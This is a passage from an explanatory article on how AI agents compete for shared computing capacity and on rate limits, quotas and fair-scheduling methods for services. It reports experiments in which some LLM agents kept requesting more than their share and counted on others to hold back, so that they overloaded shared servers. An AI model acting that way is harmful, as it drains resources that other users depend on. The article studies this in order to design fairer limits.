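When all five agents ask for four units, each gets four. If one asks for eight instead, the total requested rises to 24, and that agent gets about 5.6 units while each of the others gets about 2.8. Asking for eight gives an agent the most computing power in any single round, whatever the others do. But if all five ask for eight, each gets only two.

Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, running each three times. The first told the agents to prioritize the quality of their own work, the second told them to prioritize staying within the server's capacity, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. After each round, the agents received a report on how much the server had cut their allocations. Demand still exceeded capacity under all three prompts, though the loss was smaller with the second and third. Some agents kept their requests high and counted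 on others to reduce theirs.

The results reflect the server's rule as well as the agents' behaviour. The server cuts every allocation by the same proportion, whoever caused the overload, so an agent that holds back gets less than one that doesn't. A publisher that blocks a whole campus makes a similar mistake, because it also penalises users who didn't cause the problem. The two prompts that didn't rank the agent's own work first still reduced the excess, even though the rule rewarded agents for not holding back.

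### Repeated access to a crowded bar

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) used a well-known puzzle about a bar that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request a place when there was room for only one or two. They knew how many agents and places there were but couldn't communicate. An agent gained a point if it requested a place and there was room, or if it didn't and too many others did. Otherwise it lost a point. Each of the 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds.

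If four agents each tossed a coin to decide whether to go to a bar with two places, they would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. Groups of smaller models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and groups of larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with large and small models may have differed in other ways, such as the personalities that the prompts gave the agents.

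Coin-tossing is a demanding standard here, because the agents' goal was to earn points and not to prevent overload. Suppose an agent's three rivals all toss coins. Going then wins half the time, but staying at home wins only if all three rivals go, which happens one time in eight. A selfish agent should therefore go more often than a coin would tell it to. If every agent goes with probability $p$, going and staying are equally good when

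$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3.$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.65. If four agents each go to the bar with this probability, they overload it in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models did about as well as selfish players choosing independently, and the larger ones did worse.

The prompt's wording made a large difference. Mori and Johnson gave all the agents in some groups the same personality. These groups ran the larger models, with three agents competing for one place.

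| Personality in the prompt | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, avoids crowds | 25% |
| Does the opposite of most people | 70% |
| Expects recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Optimistic that there will be room | 89% |

If each agent tossed a coin to decide whether to go, this smaller bar would be overloaded in half of all rounds. Mori and Johnson found almost no correlation between the agents' choices from round to round in these groups, although they suggest that overload occurs because agents reason alike and so make the same choices. The cause may simply be that each agent goes too often. Three agents that each go nine times in ten will nearly always overload a bar with room for one, even if they choose independently.

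Agents that held back didn't benefit from it. Mori and Johnson sorted 154 agents from all the runs into three groups by their behaviour. The most cautious quarter requested a place in only 20% of rounds, and their longest wait for one averaged 73.5 rounds. Three of them never got a place in 100 rounds. Nearly half of the agents requested a place in about 85% of rounds, but they also seldom got one because they kept overloading the bar. The most successful agents requested a place in 59% of rounds.

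### When agents leave capacity idle

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, late 2026) seems to find the opposite problem, underuse. In the experiment, 16 agents had one job each and four rounds to get it processed. Server A was down for the first two rounds and could then handle six jobs a round, while server B could handle two a round throughout. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and each was instructed to complete its own job.

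In one test, 12 agents had to choose a server just after server A recovered. With either the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose A in 1,152 decisions. Ezaki and colleagues then added 69 words explaining that A could recover, and marked the values in the report as delayed. With these changes, Haiku chose A 99% of the time and Luna 58%. The agents had avoided A because they treated an old report as current, not out of consideration for others.

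Another test removed this uncertainty. Nine agents had one round left, and a shared record showed that server A had just processed a job. Eight of the nine jobs could still be finished, six on server A and two on server B. Ezaki and colleagues tested five models, with 24 groups each. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A, so they finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

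The agents left capacity unused because they overloaded one server and neglected the other, not because they held back. They all had the same information and tended to respond to it in the same way. The finding therefore fits with those of Huang and colleagues and of Mori and Johnson. A provider that measured only the total work done might conclude that demand was low, even while a third of the agents were having their requests refused.

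More information about the other agents didn't necessarily help. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were active had no overall effect on how often they chose A. In a separate test without any breakdown, 12 groups of 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In every group, all 16 agents went to A first, the ten that A refused moved to B, and the eight that B refused returned to A. The jobs took four rounds, although the two servers could have processed them in two.

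Giving the agents different information helped Sol and Gemini finish more jobs. Ezaki and colleagues included a random number in each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. When the nine agents had different numbers, Sol's average rose from 6.00 finished jobs to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. When all nine had the same number, Sol averaged 5.12 and Gemini 5.50. Haiku kept choosing A regardless, and Luna hardly changed. Random delays between retries also work by making the agents differ, but they don't depend on how a model responds to an unexplained number.

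### What carries over to real services

Most of these samples are small. Piatti and colleagues and Rehm ran each model five times per condition, as did *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses the same fishing game. A model that preserves the lake half the time has a 19% chance of doing so in at least four of five runs, so small differences between models mean little. Ezaki and colleagues collected 64,302 decisions, but even they got different results from the same prompt in different batches. Without the record of A's success, for example, Haiku chose A 26% of the time in one batch and 45% in another.

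The instructions also influence how selfish the agents appear. Huang and colleagues told the agents in the processor queue to maximise their own profit, and Mori and Johnson's agents were playing for points, so these agents were partly following instructions when they competed. A research agent usually has instructions about its task and none about other users. The tests by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues and by Ezaki and colleagues come closest to this situation. Their agents had a job to do and no rival to beat, but they still drained the reserve and crowded the server.

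A larger difference is that the agents in these games knew they were sharing something limited. GovSim's agents knew how the fish reproduced, and Mori and Johnson's knew how many places the bar had. The student's agent has no such information, because the publisher keeps its threshold secret and nothing on the website mentions the hospital doctor. The experiments test whether agents hold back when given a reason to, but many deployed agents are never given one. Agents could therefore hold back less on real services than in the simulations.

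A daily quota also gives an agent less reason to hold back than a lake does. Fish left in the lake multiply, so an agent that catches less this month can catch more later. A quota of 10,000 requests resets at midnight whether the agents have used all of it or none, so an agent that leaves some unused helps only other people. A journal licence is more like the lake, because an agent that takes too much can lose its own access, so an agent that knew the threshold would have a selfish reason to stay below it.

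The simulated agents were also equals, and in GovSim they could negotiate. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to extract the resource. On a campus, one student's agent can start twenty copies while the doctor makes a single request, and neither can contact the other. The improvements that Piatti and colleagues found from conversation are therefore unlikely on a campus unless someone builds a way for users or their agents to communicate.

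Instructions are easier to transfer. An operator could tell an agent that other people share the service and that it should use as little as the task allows. Results from the fishing game, the shared server and the bar suggest that such an instruction can reduce demand, sometimes by a lot. But the hospital doctor can't see or change the prompt of the student's agent. None of the wordings Huang and colleagues tried kept demand within the server's capacity, and they suggest that hard limits may be necessary.

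## How do rate limits and quotas work, and what do they miss?

A service limits a caller by counting the caller's requests and refusing any that would take the count over a maximum. The main methods differ in how soon old requests stop counting, which determines how large a burst the caller can send. None of them is enough to control an agent, because an agent that runs continuously can make a very large number of requests while staying under a rate limit, and a request count doesn't measure how much work each request causes.

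The service also has to decide whose requests to count together. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012), the internet standard for refusing excess requests, leaves this open. A service may identify callers by their login or by a cookie, and it may count requests for one resource, on one server or across several. If five servers each allow 100 requests a minute and don't share their counts, a caller that uses all five can make 500 requests a minute. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the limits on its API apply to a whole organisation, so one employee's agent can use up the limit for everyone else there.

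### Fixed and sliding windows

The simplest rate-limiting method is a fixed window. Suppose a library catalogue allows each caller 100 requests a minute. At the start of each minute, the software sets the caller's count to zero. It adds one for each request, and once the count reaches 100, it refuses further requests until the next minute.

The weakness is at the boundary between two minutes. If an agent sends 100 requests at 12:00:59 and another 100 at 12:01:00, each minute's count stays within the limit, but the catalogue receives 200 requests within two seconds.

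A fixed reset time can also bring many callers back at once. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, gives the example of a daily quota that resets at 18:00. Callers who used up their quota during the day are all likely to return then. The service can spread them out by adding a small random amount to the waiting time it gives each caller.

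A sliding window removes the boundary by counting the requests admitted in the 60 seconds before each new one. The service stores a timestamp for each request it admits and deletes it once it is 60 seconds old. If fewer than 100 timestamps remain, it admits the new request. An agent that sends 100 requests at 12:00:59 must therefore wait until 12:01:59 to send another. However, the service must store up to 100 timestamps for each caller instead of one count, and a weekly quota of 50,000 requests would require up to 50,000.

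A version that uses less memory estimates the number of requests in the last 60 seconds from the totals for the current minute and the one before. At 12:01:15, three-quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds. If the caller sent 80 requests in that minute and has sent 30 in this one, the estimate is 0.75 × 80 + 30 = 90, so a service with a limit of 100 will admit ten more.

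This estimate assumes that the previous minute's requests were evenly spread. If they all came in the last second of that minute, the estimate falls too early, and the caller can send nearly 200 requests in just under a minute. It can't send them all within two seconds, as it could with a fixed window, so the worst burst is about half as large.

### Token buckets

A token bucket gives each caller a store of permits that refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one permit, and the service refuses requests when none are left. Engineers call these permits tokens, but they are unrelated to the units of text that model providers charge for.

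Let $B$ be the most permits the bucket can hold, $r$ the number added each second, and $b$ the number left after the last update, at time $t_0$. When a request arrives at time $t$, the software first updates the bucket:

$$b \leftarrow \min\bigl(B,\; b + r\,(t - t_0)\bigr).$$

If $b$ is at least 1, the service subtracts 1 and admits the request; otherwise it refuses the request. In both cases it records $t$ as the new $t_0$. The service needs to store only two numbers per caller, and it admits at most $B + rs$ requests in any period of $s$ seconds.

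AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, limits the call that lists a customer's servers with a bucket of 100 permits that refills at 20 a second. Each request uses one permit, so a program that has been idle can send 100 requests at once and then 20 a second. If it empties the bucket and pauses for three seconds, it has 60 permits. After five seconds the bucket is full, and a longer pause adds nothing.

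A token bucket's capacity sets the maximum size of a burst, and its refill rate sets the long-run request rate. AWS calls these the burst rate and the sustained rate. A provider that advertises only "60 requests a minute" doesn't say how large a burst it allows. Anthropic also uses token buckets, and warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. An agent that sends ten requests at once could then have nine of them refused, even if it sends nothing else that minute.

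The methods allow very different bursts under the same advertised limit of 100 requests a minute:

| Method | Most requests in 2 seconds | Most in 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 200 | 200 |
| Exact sliding window | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated sliding window | 103 | just under 200 |
| Token bucket, 100 permits | 103 | about 200 |
| Token bucket, 1 permit | 4 | about 100 |

### Concurrency limits

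To enforce a concurrency limit, the software adds one to a counter when a request starts and subtracts one when it ends. While the counter is at the limit, the software refuses new requests or makes them wait. If a program crashes during a request, the software may never subtract that request, so it also needs a time limit after which it subtracts the request automatically.

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, allows at most 100 requests at once and ends any request that takes more than 10 seconds to process, according to its *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API*.

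Under a concurrency limit of 100 requests, a caller whose requests take 10 seconds each can complete 10 a second, and one whose requests take a tenth of a second can complete 1,000 a second. So when an overloaded service slows down, the limit automatically reduces how fast callers can send requests. But it does little to restrain an agent that sends many quick requests, so a service usually needs a rate limit as well.

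### Why a rate limit needs a quota beside it

A token bucket that refills at 10 permits a second lets an agent that never pauses send 864,000 requests a day. A person who makes one request every 30 seconds for eight hours sends 960. Both stay within the same limit, but the agent sends 900 times as many requests.

Such an agent can use up a quota that many people share, so each user also needs a limit over a longer period. A university that buys 100,000 database searches a day might give each user a daily quota of 5,000. But with only this quota, a user could send all 5,000 in one second, so Polli and colleagues recommend pairing a quota over a long window with a limit over a short one.

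Two layers of limits may still let an agent use up a daily quota early. At 10 requests a second, an agent uses up a quota of 5,000 in just over eight minutes, and its principal has nothing left for the rest of the day. One example in the draft combines a limit of 5,000 requests a day with one of 1,000 an hour. If the day starts at midnight, the caller can't run out before 4 a.m., and someone who notices a runaway agent after an hour can still save most of the quota.

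### What a refused caller receives

Nottingham and Fielding recommend that a 429 reply, the standard refusal, explain the problem, but it doesn't have to include a wait time. A server doesn't have to reply at all. Sending refusals takes some work, so a server flooded with requests may drop the connections instead.

An agent then sees a network failure and may retry immediately when it should slow down. This server behavior is reasonable during an attack, but it gives a well-behaved agent too little information.

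When a caller has used up its hourly allowance, GitHub's query service returns status code 200, which normally means success, and puts the refusal in an error message. A model that reads the message will probably interpret it correctly, but a script the model wrote may check only the status code, record the refusal as a result and send the next request. GitHub warns that it may ban software that keeps sending requests after a refusal.

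### The RateLimit header fields

An agent learns about a limit from a refusal only after exceeding it. The draft by Polli and colleagues defines two fields that a server can add to its ordinary replies so that callers can slow down before they reach the limit. RateLimit-Policy gives the rule, such as 5,000 requests a day. RateLimit shows how much of the quota is left and how long it has to last.

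In the example with hourly and daily quotas, a caller has sent 4,900 requests in the first 14 hours of the day. The server reports that 100 are left for the next 10 hours:

`RateLimit: "day";r=100;t=36000`

Here `r` is the remaining quota and `t` the number of seconds. An agent's software could use these values to send one request every six minutes, or to tell its principal that only 100 more papers fit within today's quota. The quota can count requests, bytes of content or simultaneous requests, so the same fields also work for concurrency limits.

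The draft also gives servers a standard way to report whether they refused a request because the caller exceeded its quota, because the service temporarily has less capacity, or because the caller's pattern of requests looks abnormal. A journal platform could send the last reason to the doctoral student's agent after its first few dozen downloads, and the agent's software could then stop before the platform blocked the campus.

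However, the server may still refuse a caller that has quota left, for example because the service is overloaded. The remaining quota can also mislead agents that share it. If twenty people's agents share the daily quota in the example, each may see that 100 requests are left and plan to use them all, for a total of 2,000.

The fields aren't a standard yet. They are still in a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The current revision, number 11, dates from 23 May 2026 and expires on 24 November unless the group replaces it. In June, the IETF's *Building Blocks for HTTP APIs (httpapi)* still listed the draft as a working-group document, while another of the group's drafts had reached "last call", the final round of comments.

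In January, Pardue reviewed the previous revision in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*. He thought the technical design seemed sound but marked the document "Not Ready", mostly because of many small imprecisions. His largest concern was that services could add their own parameters without clear rules, so two services might use the same name for different things. Revision 11 kept the sentence he called "dangerously permissive".

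Until the IETF settles on a standard, agents must handle many incompatible headers. Polli and colleagues list services that give times in seconds, in milliseconds or as a date. An agent that reads 60,000 milliseconds as seconds waits almost 17 hours instead of a minute, while one that reads 60 seconds as milliseconds retries almost immediately.

### When requests differ in cost

A limit on the number of requests works well only if all requests take about the same amount of work. In a library catalogue, fetching a record by its number might mean reading one row, while searching for a phrase that the catalogue hasn't indexed might mean scanning ten million. A limit of 60 requests a minute would then let a caller make the database read anywhere from 60 rows to 600 million each minute.

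Calls to a language model vary in the same way. One call might use 200 tokens to answer a short question, while another uses 200,000 because it includes a stack of papers. Two agents that each make 50 calls a minute could use 10,000 and 10 million tokens in that minute.

GitHub addresses this by assigning points to each query. Its GraphQL interface lets a program ask for nested lists in a single request. In GitHub's example, a query asks for up to 100 of a user's projects, up to 50 reported issues in each project, and up to 60 labels on each issue. This takes one internal request for the list of projects, 100 for the lists of issues, and 5,000 for the lists of labels. GitHub divides the total of 5,101 by 100 and rounds, so the query counts as 51 points.

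Most GitHub users get 5,000 points an hour, which allows 98 queries of this size or 5,000 of the smallest, which use one point each. If GitHub instead allowed 5,000 queries an hour whatever their size, a caller sending queries this large could trigger 25.5 million internal requests an hour, compared with about 500,000 under the points system.

AWS limits some actions by how many resources they create. According to its *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API*, starting virtual servers uses one permit per server, from a bucket that holds 1,000 permits and refills at two per second. Starting 1,000 servers uses the same number of permits in one request as in four requests for 250 each, so a program can't get around the limit by asking for more servers in each request.

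A service can also limit computing time. GitHub allows 90 seconds of processor time per 60 seconds of real time, the equivalent of keeping one and a half processors busy. This limit catches requests that use more computing time than a formula predicts. But it is harder for an agent to follow, because the agent can count its requests but can't see how much processor time they use. GitHub suggests estimating that from the response time.

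Anthropic sets separate per-minute limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens for model calls. For most of its models, input that it has already processed and cached doesn't count towards the input limit. An organisation with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore process 10 million if 80% come from the cache. This rule greatly helps agents that resend the whole conversation on every turn, and it makes the limit reflect the provider's costs better than a plain token count would.

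None of these measures suits every service. For journal publishers, whose main worry is probably copying, the number of articles is the better unit.

### Charging before the cost is clear

Limits based on the resources a request uses are hard to apply in practice because that amount is often unknown until the request finishes. The length of a model's answer is unknown until the model stops generating it, and a database can only estimate how many rows a query will read.

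Services usually reserve an estimated amount of quota before starting a request and correct it afterward. If the service estimates that the request will use $e$ units, it subtracts $e$ from the caller's allowance at the start. When the request finishes, having used $a$ units, the service adds $e - a$ to the allowance. This returns the excess if the estimate was too high and deducts the shortfall if it was too low.

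Overestimating how many tokens calls will use can make a service refuse calls that would have fit within the limit. Suppose a laboratory may use 100,000 output tokens a minute, and its agent starts 20 calls at once, each with a maximum answer of 8,000 tokens. The service reserves the maximum for each call, so after 12 calls it has reserved 96,000 tokens and refuses the other eight. If each answer were only 500 tokens long, all 20 calls would have used 10,000 tokens.

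In October 2025, Anthropic's *Rate limits* described this kind of reservation. Anthropic estimated the output from the maximum the caller had set and adjusted the estimate at the end. It advised callers who reached the rate limit too early to lower the maximum. In the example, a maximum of 1,000 tokens would let all 20 calls start, but the service would cut off any answer that needed 1,500.

By June 2026, Anthropic had switched to counting output tokens as the model produced them and ignoring the maximum, so a cautiously high maximum no longer used up the allowance. However, a service that counts this way can admit more work than the limit covers. If the 20 answers grow to 8,000 tokens each, they need 160,000 tokens, and the service must either interrupt some of them or let the laboratory exceed its limit.

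A third method subtracts usage from the quota after each request finishes. Zuplo, which sells API management software, describes a setup that lets each response through and then subtracts its tokens from what is available to later requests. This is simple, but a caller with one token left can still make a call that uses 50,000. An agent with 20 sub-agents can make 20 such calls at once, because no call's tokens have been subtracted when the next one starts.

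The service can keep this overshoot small by also limiting how many requests a caller can run at once and how long each can run. If it allows 20 requests at once and ends each after 10 seconds, the caller can exceed its allowance by at most 200 seconds of work. GitHub has both kinds of limit, and it also deducts extra points from the caller's allowance for the next hour when a request times out. An agent that keeps retrying a query that is too large therefore has fewer points left for queries that would succeed.

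### Do limits made for people hamper agents?

Some developers complain that limits are too strict for agents. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) made a similar complaint early on, in *Beyond the Sum*. They argue that providers usually set rate limits and quotas for human-driven use, and that these limits "can severely constrain AI agents' ability to operate efficiently" because agents may need to send many requests in parallel. They add that websites split information over many pages to avoid overwhelming human readers, so an agent must fetch the pages one after another.

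Suppose an agent sends 40 requests in five seconds and then spends five minutes working on the results. If the service allows 30 requests a minute, it refuses ten of them, although the agent averages only about eight a minute. Zuplo describes agents that make 10 to 50 calls in seconds and then none for minutes.

It's unclear how often this stops useful work, because there seem to be no independent figures. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino give no measurements, and they want agents to buy and sell independently in digital markets, which limits hinder. Zuplo sells the kind of software it recommends.

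Limits based on human habits can also be too loose for agents. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be generous for a person who uses a service for half an hour a day, but that person can still send at most 1,800 requests a day. An agent that runs all day can send 86,400 under the same limit. Simply raising the limit to accommodate bursts would let the agent send even more.

A token bucket with a large capacity and a slow refill deals with both problems. If it holds 50 permits and refills at 10 a minute, it admits the agent's burst of 40 requests and is full again four minutes later. An agent that never pauses can send about 14,450 requests on the first day. A fixed window of 50 requests a minute would also admit the burst, but it would let the agent that never pauses send 72,000 requests a day.

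Some services penalise sudden increases in use. Anthropic, for example, may refuse requests from an organisation whose use rises sharply, and it advises customers to increase their traffic gradually. An agent that starts twenty sub-agents in the same second increases traffic abruptly. Starting them over ten minutes would barely delay an overnight job, but it would annoy someone waiting for an answer.

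Agents often send more requests than they need, even when the information they want is spread over many pages. An agent that collects 5,000 records at 10 a page sends 500 requests, but at 100 a page, the most GitHub allows in a list, it would send 50. GitHub recommends that programs subscribe to notifications instead of repeatedly checking for changes. An agent that checks every five seconds whether a software test has finished sends 720 requests in an hour, whereas a notification takes one message.

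The complaint is strongest when a service has plenty of spare capacity and its limit reflects only how fast people read, and much weaker when the limit reflects what the equipment can do. If a database can run at most 20 large queries at once, giving an agent more of those 20 slots leaves fewer for other users.

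## How can capacity be divided so that one heavy user cannot starve the rest?

A service can protect light users by dividing its capacity among the people or organisations it serves and giving a heavy user only what the others leave unused. Network engineers worked out how to do this decades ago, and researchers have since adapted their methods to language models and agents. The methods fail if one user can appear to be many. Most also assume capacity renews continuously, which isn't true of a daily quota.

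### A cap within a cap

Buildkite, whose software automatically builds and tests code, limits API use both for each customer's organisation as a whole and for each user within it. If someone reaches the per-user limit, Buildkite restricts only that user's requests. Machine users, which are accounts for programs, have a separate limit that can be higher.

For existing customers, however, Buildkite initially set the per-user cap equal to the organisation's cap. This default avoided breaking programs that already worked, but a single runaway script could still use up the organisation's whole quota unless the customer asked Buildkite support for a stricter limit.

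A lower cap may also protect less than it seems to. Suppose an organisation has 50 users and a limit of 10,000 requests an hour. If each user may send 1,000, one runaway agent leaves 9,000 for everyone else, but ten leave nothing. Guaranteeing every user an equal share would require a cap of 200, which would hold an agent running alone at night to 2% of the capacity. A cap in between is usually reasonable because ten agents rarely run out of control in the same hour, though they might if they all run the same tool and it receives a faulty update.

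### Max-min fairness

Max-min fairness guarantees each user a share of the capacity without wasting what others don't want. The service first splits the capacity equally. Users who want less than an equal share get only what they want, and the service splits what they leave equally among the others. It repeats this until nothing is left or everyone has enough. In the resulting division, no user's share can grow without shrinking the share of someone who has the same amount or less.

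Suppose a database can run 100 searches a minute and four users, A, B, C and D, want 10, 20, 30 and 400. An equal share is 25, so A and B get the 10 and 20 they want. This leaves 70 for C and D, or 35 each. C wants only 30, so D gets the remaining 40.

| User | Searches wanted | Max-min share | Share in proportion to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 2.2 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 4.3 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 6.5 |
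| D | 400 | 40 | 87.0 |

When demand exceeds the capacity $C$, a user who wants $d_i$ gets

$$x_i = \min(d_i, \lambda), \qquad \sum_i x_i = C.$$

The level $\lambda$, here 40, works like a per-user cap that falls when the service is busy and rises when it is quiet.

*Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, names two useful properties of max-min fairness. Each of $n$ users can always get at least $1/n$ of the resource, and nobody benefits from asking for more than they need. If D asks for 1,000 searches, D still gets 40, whereas under proportional division D's share would rise from 87 to 94. In Huang and colleagues' shared-server experiment, agents gained by asking for too much because requests were cut proportionally. Under max-min fairness, an agent that asked for eight units while the other four asked for four each would have got four.

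A careless request can still take capacity from another user. If C asks for 400 searches but needs only 30, C and D get 35 each, and C leaves five unused that D could have used.

The rule can also give some users more than others. If one user has twice the weight of another and both want all the capacity, the first gets two-thirds of it.

But D can defeat max-min fairness if the service counts each agent as a separate user. Suppose D starts 40 agents that each ask for 10 searches. The service now has 43 callers and gives each about 2.3 searches. D's agents get 93 between them, which is more than D would have got under proportional division. A gets less than a quarter of what it needs.

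The service must therefore divide its capacity among principals first and then among each principal's agents. D's 40 agents would share 40 searches, or one each, and D would gain nothing by starting more. This works only if the service can tell that all 40 belong to D, which requires some proof of who the principal is.

### Fair queueing

Many services handle requests in the order they arrive. If an agent submits 5,000 searches at once and the service completes 10 a second, a doctor who sends one search a moment later waits more than eight minutes. With fair queueing, the service keeps a separate queue for each user and takes one request from each in turn, so the doctor waits for only a search or two.

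Taking turns is unfair if some requests are much larger than others. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) summarises the usual solution from computer networks, which gives each request a start tag and a finish tag. The start tag is normally the finish tag of the same user's previous request, and the finish tag is the start tag plus the request's length. In one common version, the service handles the request with the lowest finish tag first.

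Suppose each of the agent's searches takes 10 units of work and each of the doctor's takes 2. If both have many searches waiting, the agent's finish tags are 10, 20, 30 and so on, while the doctor's are 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and so on. The service therefore runs about five of the doctor's searches for each of the agent's, so it does about the same amount of work for each user.

Sheng and colleagues contrast fair queuing with a limit on requests per minute, which holds back a busy user even when no one else is using the server. A fair queue never leaves the server idle while someone is waiting. It lets an agent run at full speed at 3 a.m. and slows it down when readers arrive.

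This advantage becomes a weakness when users share a daily quota. Suppose a library buys 24,000 searches a day. An agent that starts at midnight and runs 10 searches a second uses them all in 40 minutes. This is fair under the queue's rules, because nobody else was waiting.

The library could instead release 1,000 searches an hour and divide each hour's release by max-min fairness. By 9 a.m., the agent would have used at most 9,000 searches, and readers could compete with it on equal terms for each later release. Searches left over from a quiet hour could carry over to the next. However, a job the agent could have finished in 40 minutes may take all day.

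### When the service can run out of more than one thing

A database may run short of memory while its processors are half idle, or the reverse. If one user's queries need a lot of memory and another's need a lot of processor time, it isn't obvious how to divide capacity equally between them. Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness for this problem in 2011.

A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest fraction of. The method applies max-min fairness to those fractions. In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, so B's dominant resource is processors.

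The scheduler always gives the next task to the user with the smaller dominant share. A ends up with three tasks, which use 12 of the 18 gigabytes, and B with two tasks, which use 6 of the 9 processors, so both have a dominant share of two-thirds. The scheduler stops there because all 9 processors are busy, although 4 gigabytes remain free.

If each user had taken half of the cluster, A could have run only two whole tasks and B only one. Both are better off sharing, because each needs a lot of a resource that the other needs little of.

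The calculation treats the cluster as one large machine. Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, show that this can produce a division that doesn't fit on the individual servers. Suppose the same processors and memory are split between two servers, one with 1 processor and 14 gigabytes and the other with 8 processors and 4 gigabytes. A can then run only one task on each, because the first server runs out of processors and the second runs out of memory. Wang and colleagues extend the method to such clusters by comparing users' shares of the whole pool while allocating only what fits on each server.

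### The Virtual Token Counter

A language-model server can't calculate a finish tag in advance, because it doesn't know how long an answer will be. Sheng and colleagues therefore built the Virtual Token Counter, which charges each client for tokens as the server processes them. Whenever the server has room for another request, it takes one from the waiting client with the lowest count.

Generating an output token usually takes more computing resources than processing an input token, so output tokens can have a higher weight. Suppose each input token counts as 1 and each output token as 2. An agent's request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens adds 3,000 to its count, while a person's question with 200 input tokens and 150 output tokens adds 500. The agent's request therefore uses as much quota as six of the person's questions.

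A client that returns after a break could have a very low count and take over the server until it caught up. To prevent this, the method raises the returning client's count to at least the lowest count among the clients already waiting, so clients can't save up unused service for a later burst.

Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on how unequal the service can become. Let $w_p$ and $w_q$ be the weights of input and output tokens, $L$ the longest input, and $M$ the most tokens the server can process in one batch. If clients $f$ and $g$ both always have requests waiting, the difference between the service they receive, $W_f$ and $W_g$, satisfies

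$$|W_f - W_g| \le 2\max(w_p L,\; w_q M).$$

The limit on the gap between clients doesn't grow with time. If a batch holds 10,000 tokens and output tokens count double, the gap is at most 40,000 units. Once each client has received about 10 million units, that is 0.4% of each client's total. No scheduler that keeps the server busy and never interrupts an answer can guarantee a gap smaller than about half this limit.

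The method also limits how long a previously idle client must wait. The maximum wait depends on the number of other clients, not on how many requests each one sends. If one of four users runs 40 agents that each count as a client, a newcomer competes with 43 clients instead of four, and its maximum wait grows roughly tenfold.

Later papers question whether tokens are the right thing to count. *Equinox* (2025) argues that a token count isn't a universal measure of fairness, and combines weighted tokens with the delay users experience. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) limits how much longer each token can take than it would if the client had the server to itself.

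Measurements by Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* support the criticism. When they made the text in each request 32 times longer without changing the number of simultaneous requests, two of the three models they tested took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long to generate a token, though the third took only 1.1 times as long. An agent that carries a long conversation from turn to turn can therefore use much more of a server than its token count suggests.

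### Fairness for a whole agent task

Treating each request fairly can still be unfair to an agent, because each of its steps waits for the one before. If every model call waits an extra three seconds, someone asking one question hardly notices, but an agent making 100 calls in a row finishes five minutes late.

*SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) schedules an agent's whole task as a unit and judges fairness by how long tasks take to finish. On 64 graphics processors, it completed coding and web-browsing tasks 1.64 times as fast, on average, as a widely used server that schedules each call separately, but its peak throughput was about 30% lower than that of a scheduler designed to get the most total work done. The fairness rule also needs an estimate of how long each task will take, and that estimate may be wrong for a new kind of agent.

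Lee and colleagues avoid that estimate by measuring how far each task has already fallen behind. They begin with the task's slowdown, the time it has taken on the shared server divided by the time it would have taken alone. If two tasks each wait ten minutes, and one needs a minute of work while the other needs an hour, their slowdowns are 11 and about 1.17.

Because every task slows down on a crowded server, Lee and colleagues compare the result with what an equal division among active tasks would give. A score of 1 means a task has received its fair share, and a higher score means it has fallen behind. Their scheduler, Duru, serves the tasks with the highest scores first. It can also admit a task that has waited too long, even when memory is full.

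One of their tests shows why a provider might not get this fairness by accident. A server can save work by keeping an agent's conversation in memory while the agent waits for a tool, but the conversation then takes up space that other agents need. Keeping conversations in memory reduced the typical task's score from 1.4 to 1.0, but raised the 99th percentile, which only the worst 1% of tasks exceed, from 6.6 to 10.7. A provider that looked only at the typical task would have seen an improvement.

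Lee and colleagues tested Duru with recorded work from coding agents, in 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. Duru reduced the 99th-percentile score by an average of 44.4% compared with an existing agent scheduler, and its total throughput was between 91.8% and 127.4% of that scheduler's. The score was worse in one combination, where long inputs slowed the answers being generated alongside them.

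They also simulated 48 hours of traffic from GitHub's Copilot coding agent. With Duru, 97.4% of tasks finished within five times the time they would have taken alone, compared with 93.4% under NVIDIA's Dynamo system. Duru needed 76 processors on average, and Dynamo needed 89. Fairness therefore doesn't always reduce throughput, although Guo and colleagues' result shows that it can.

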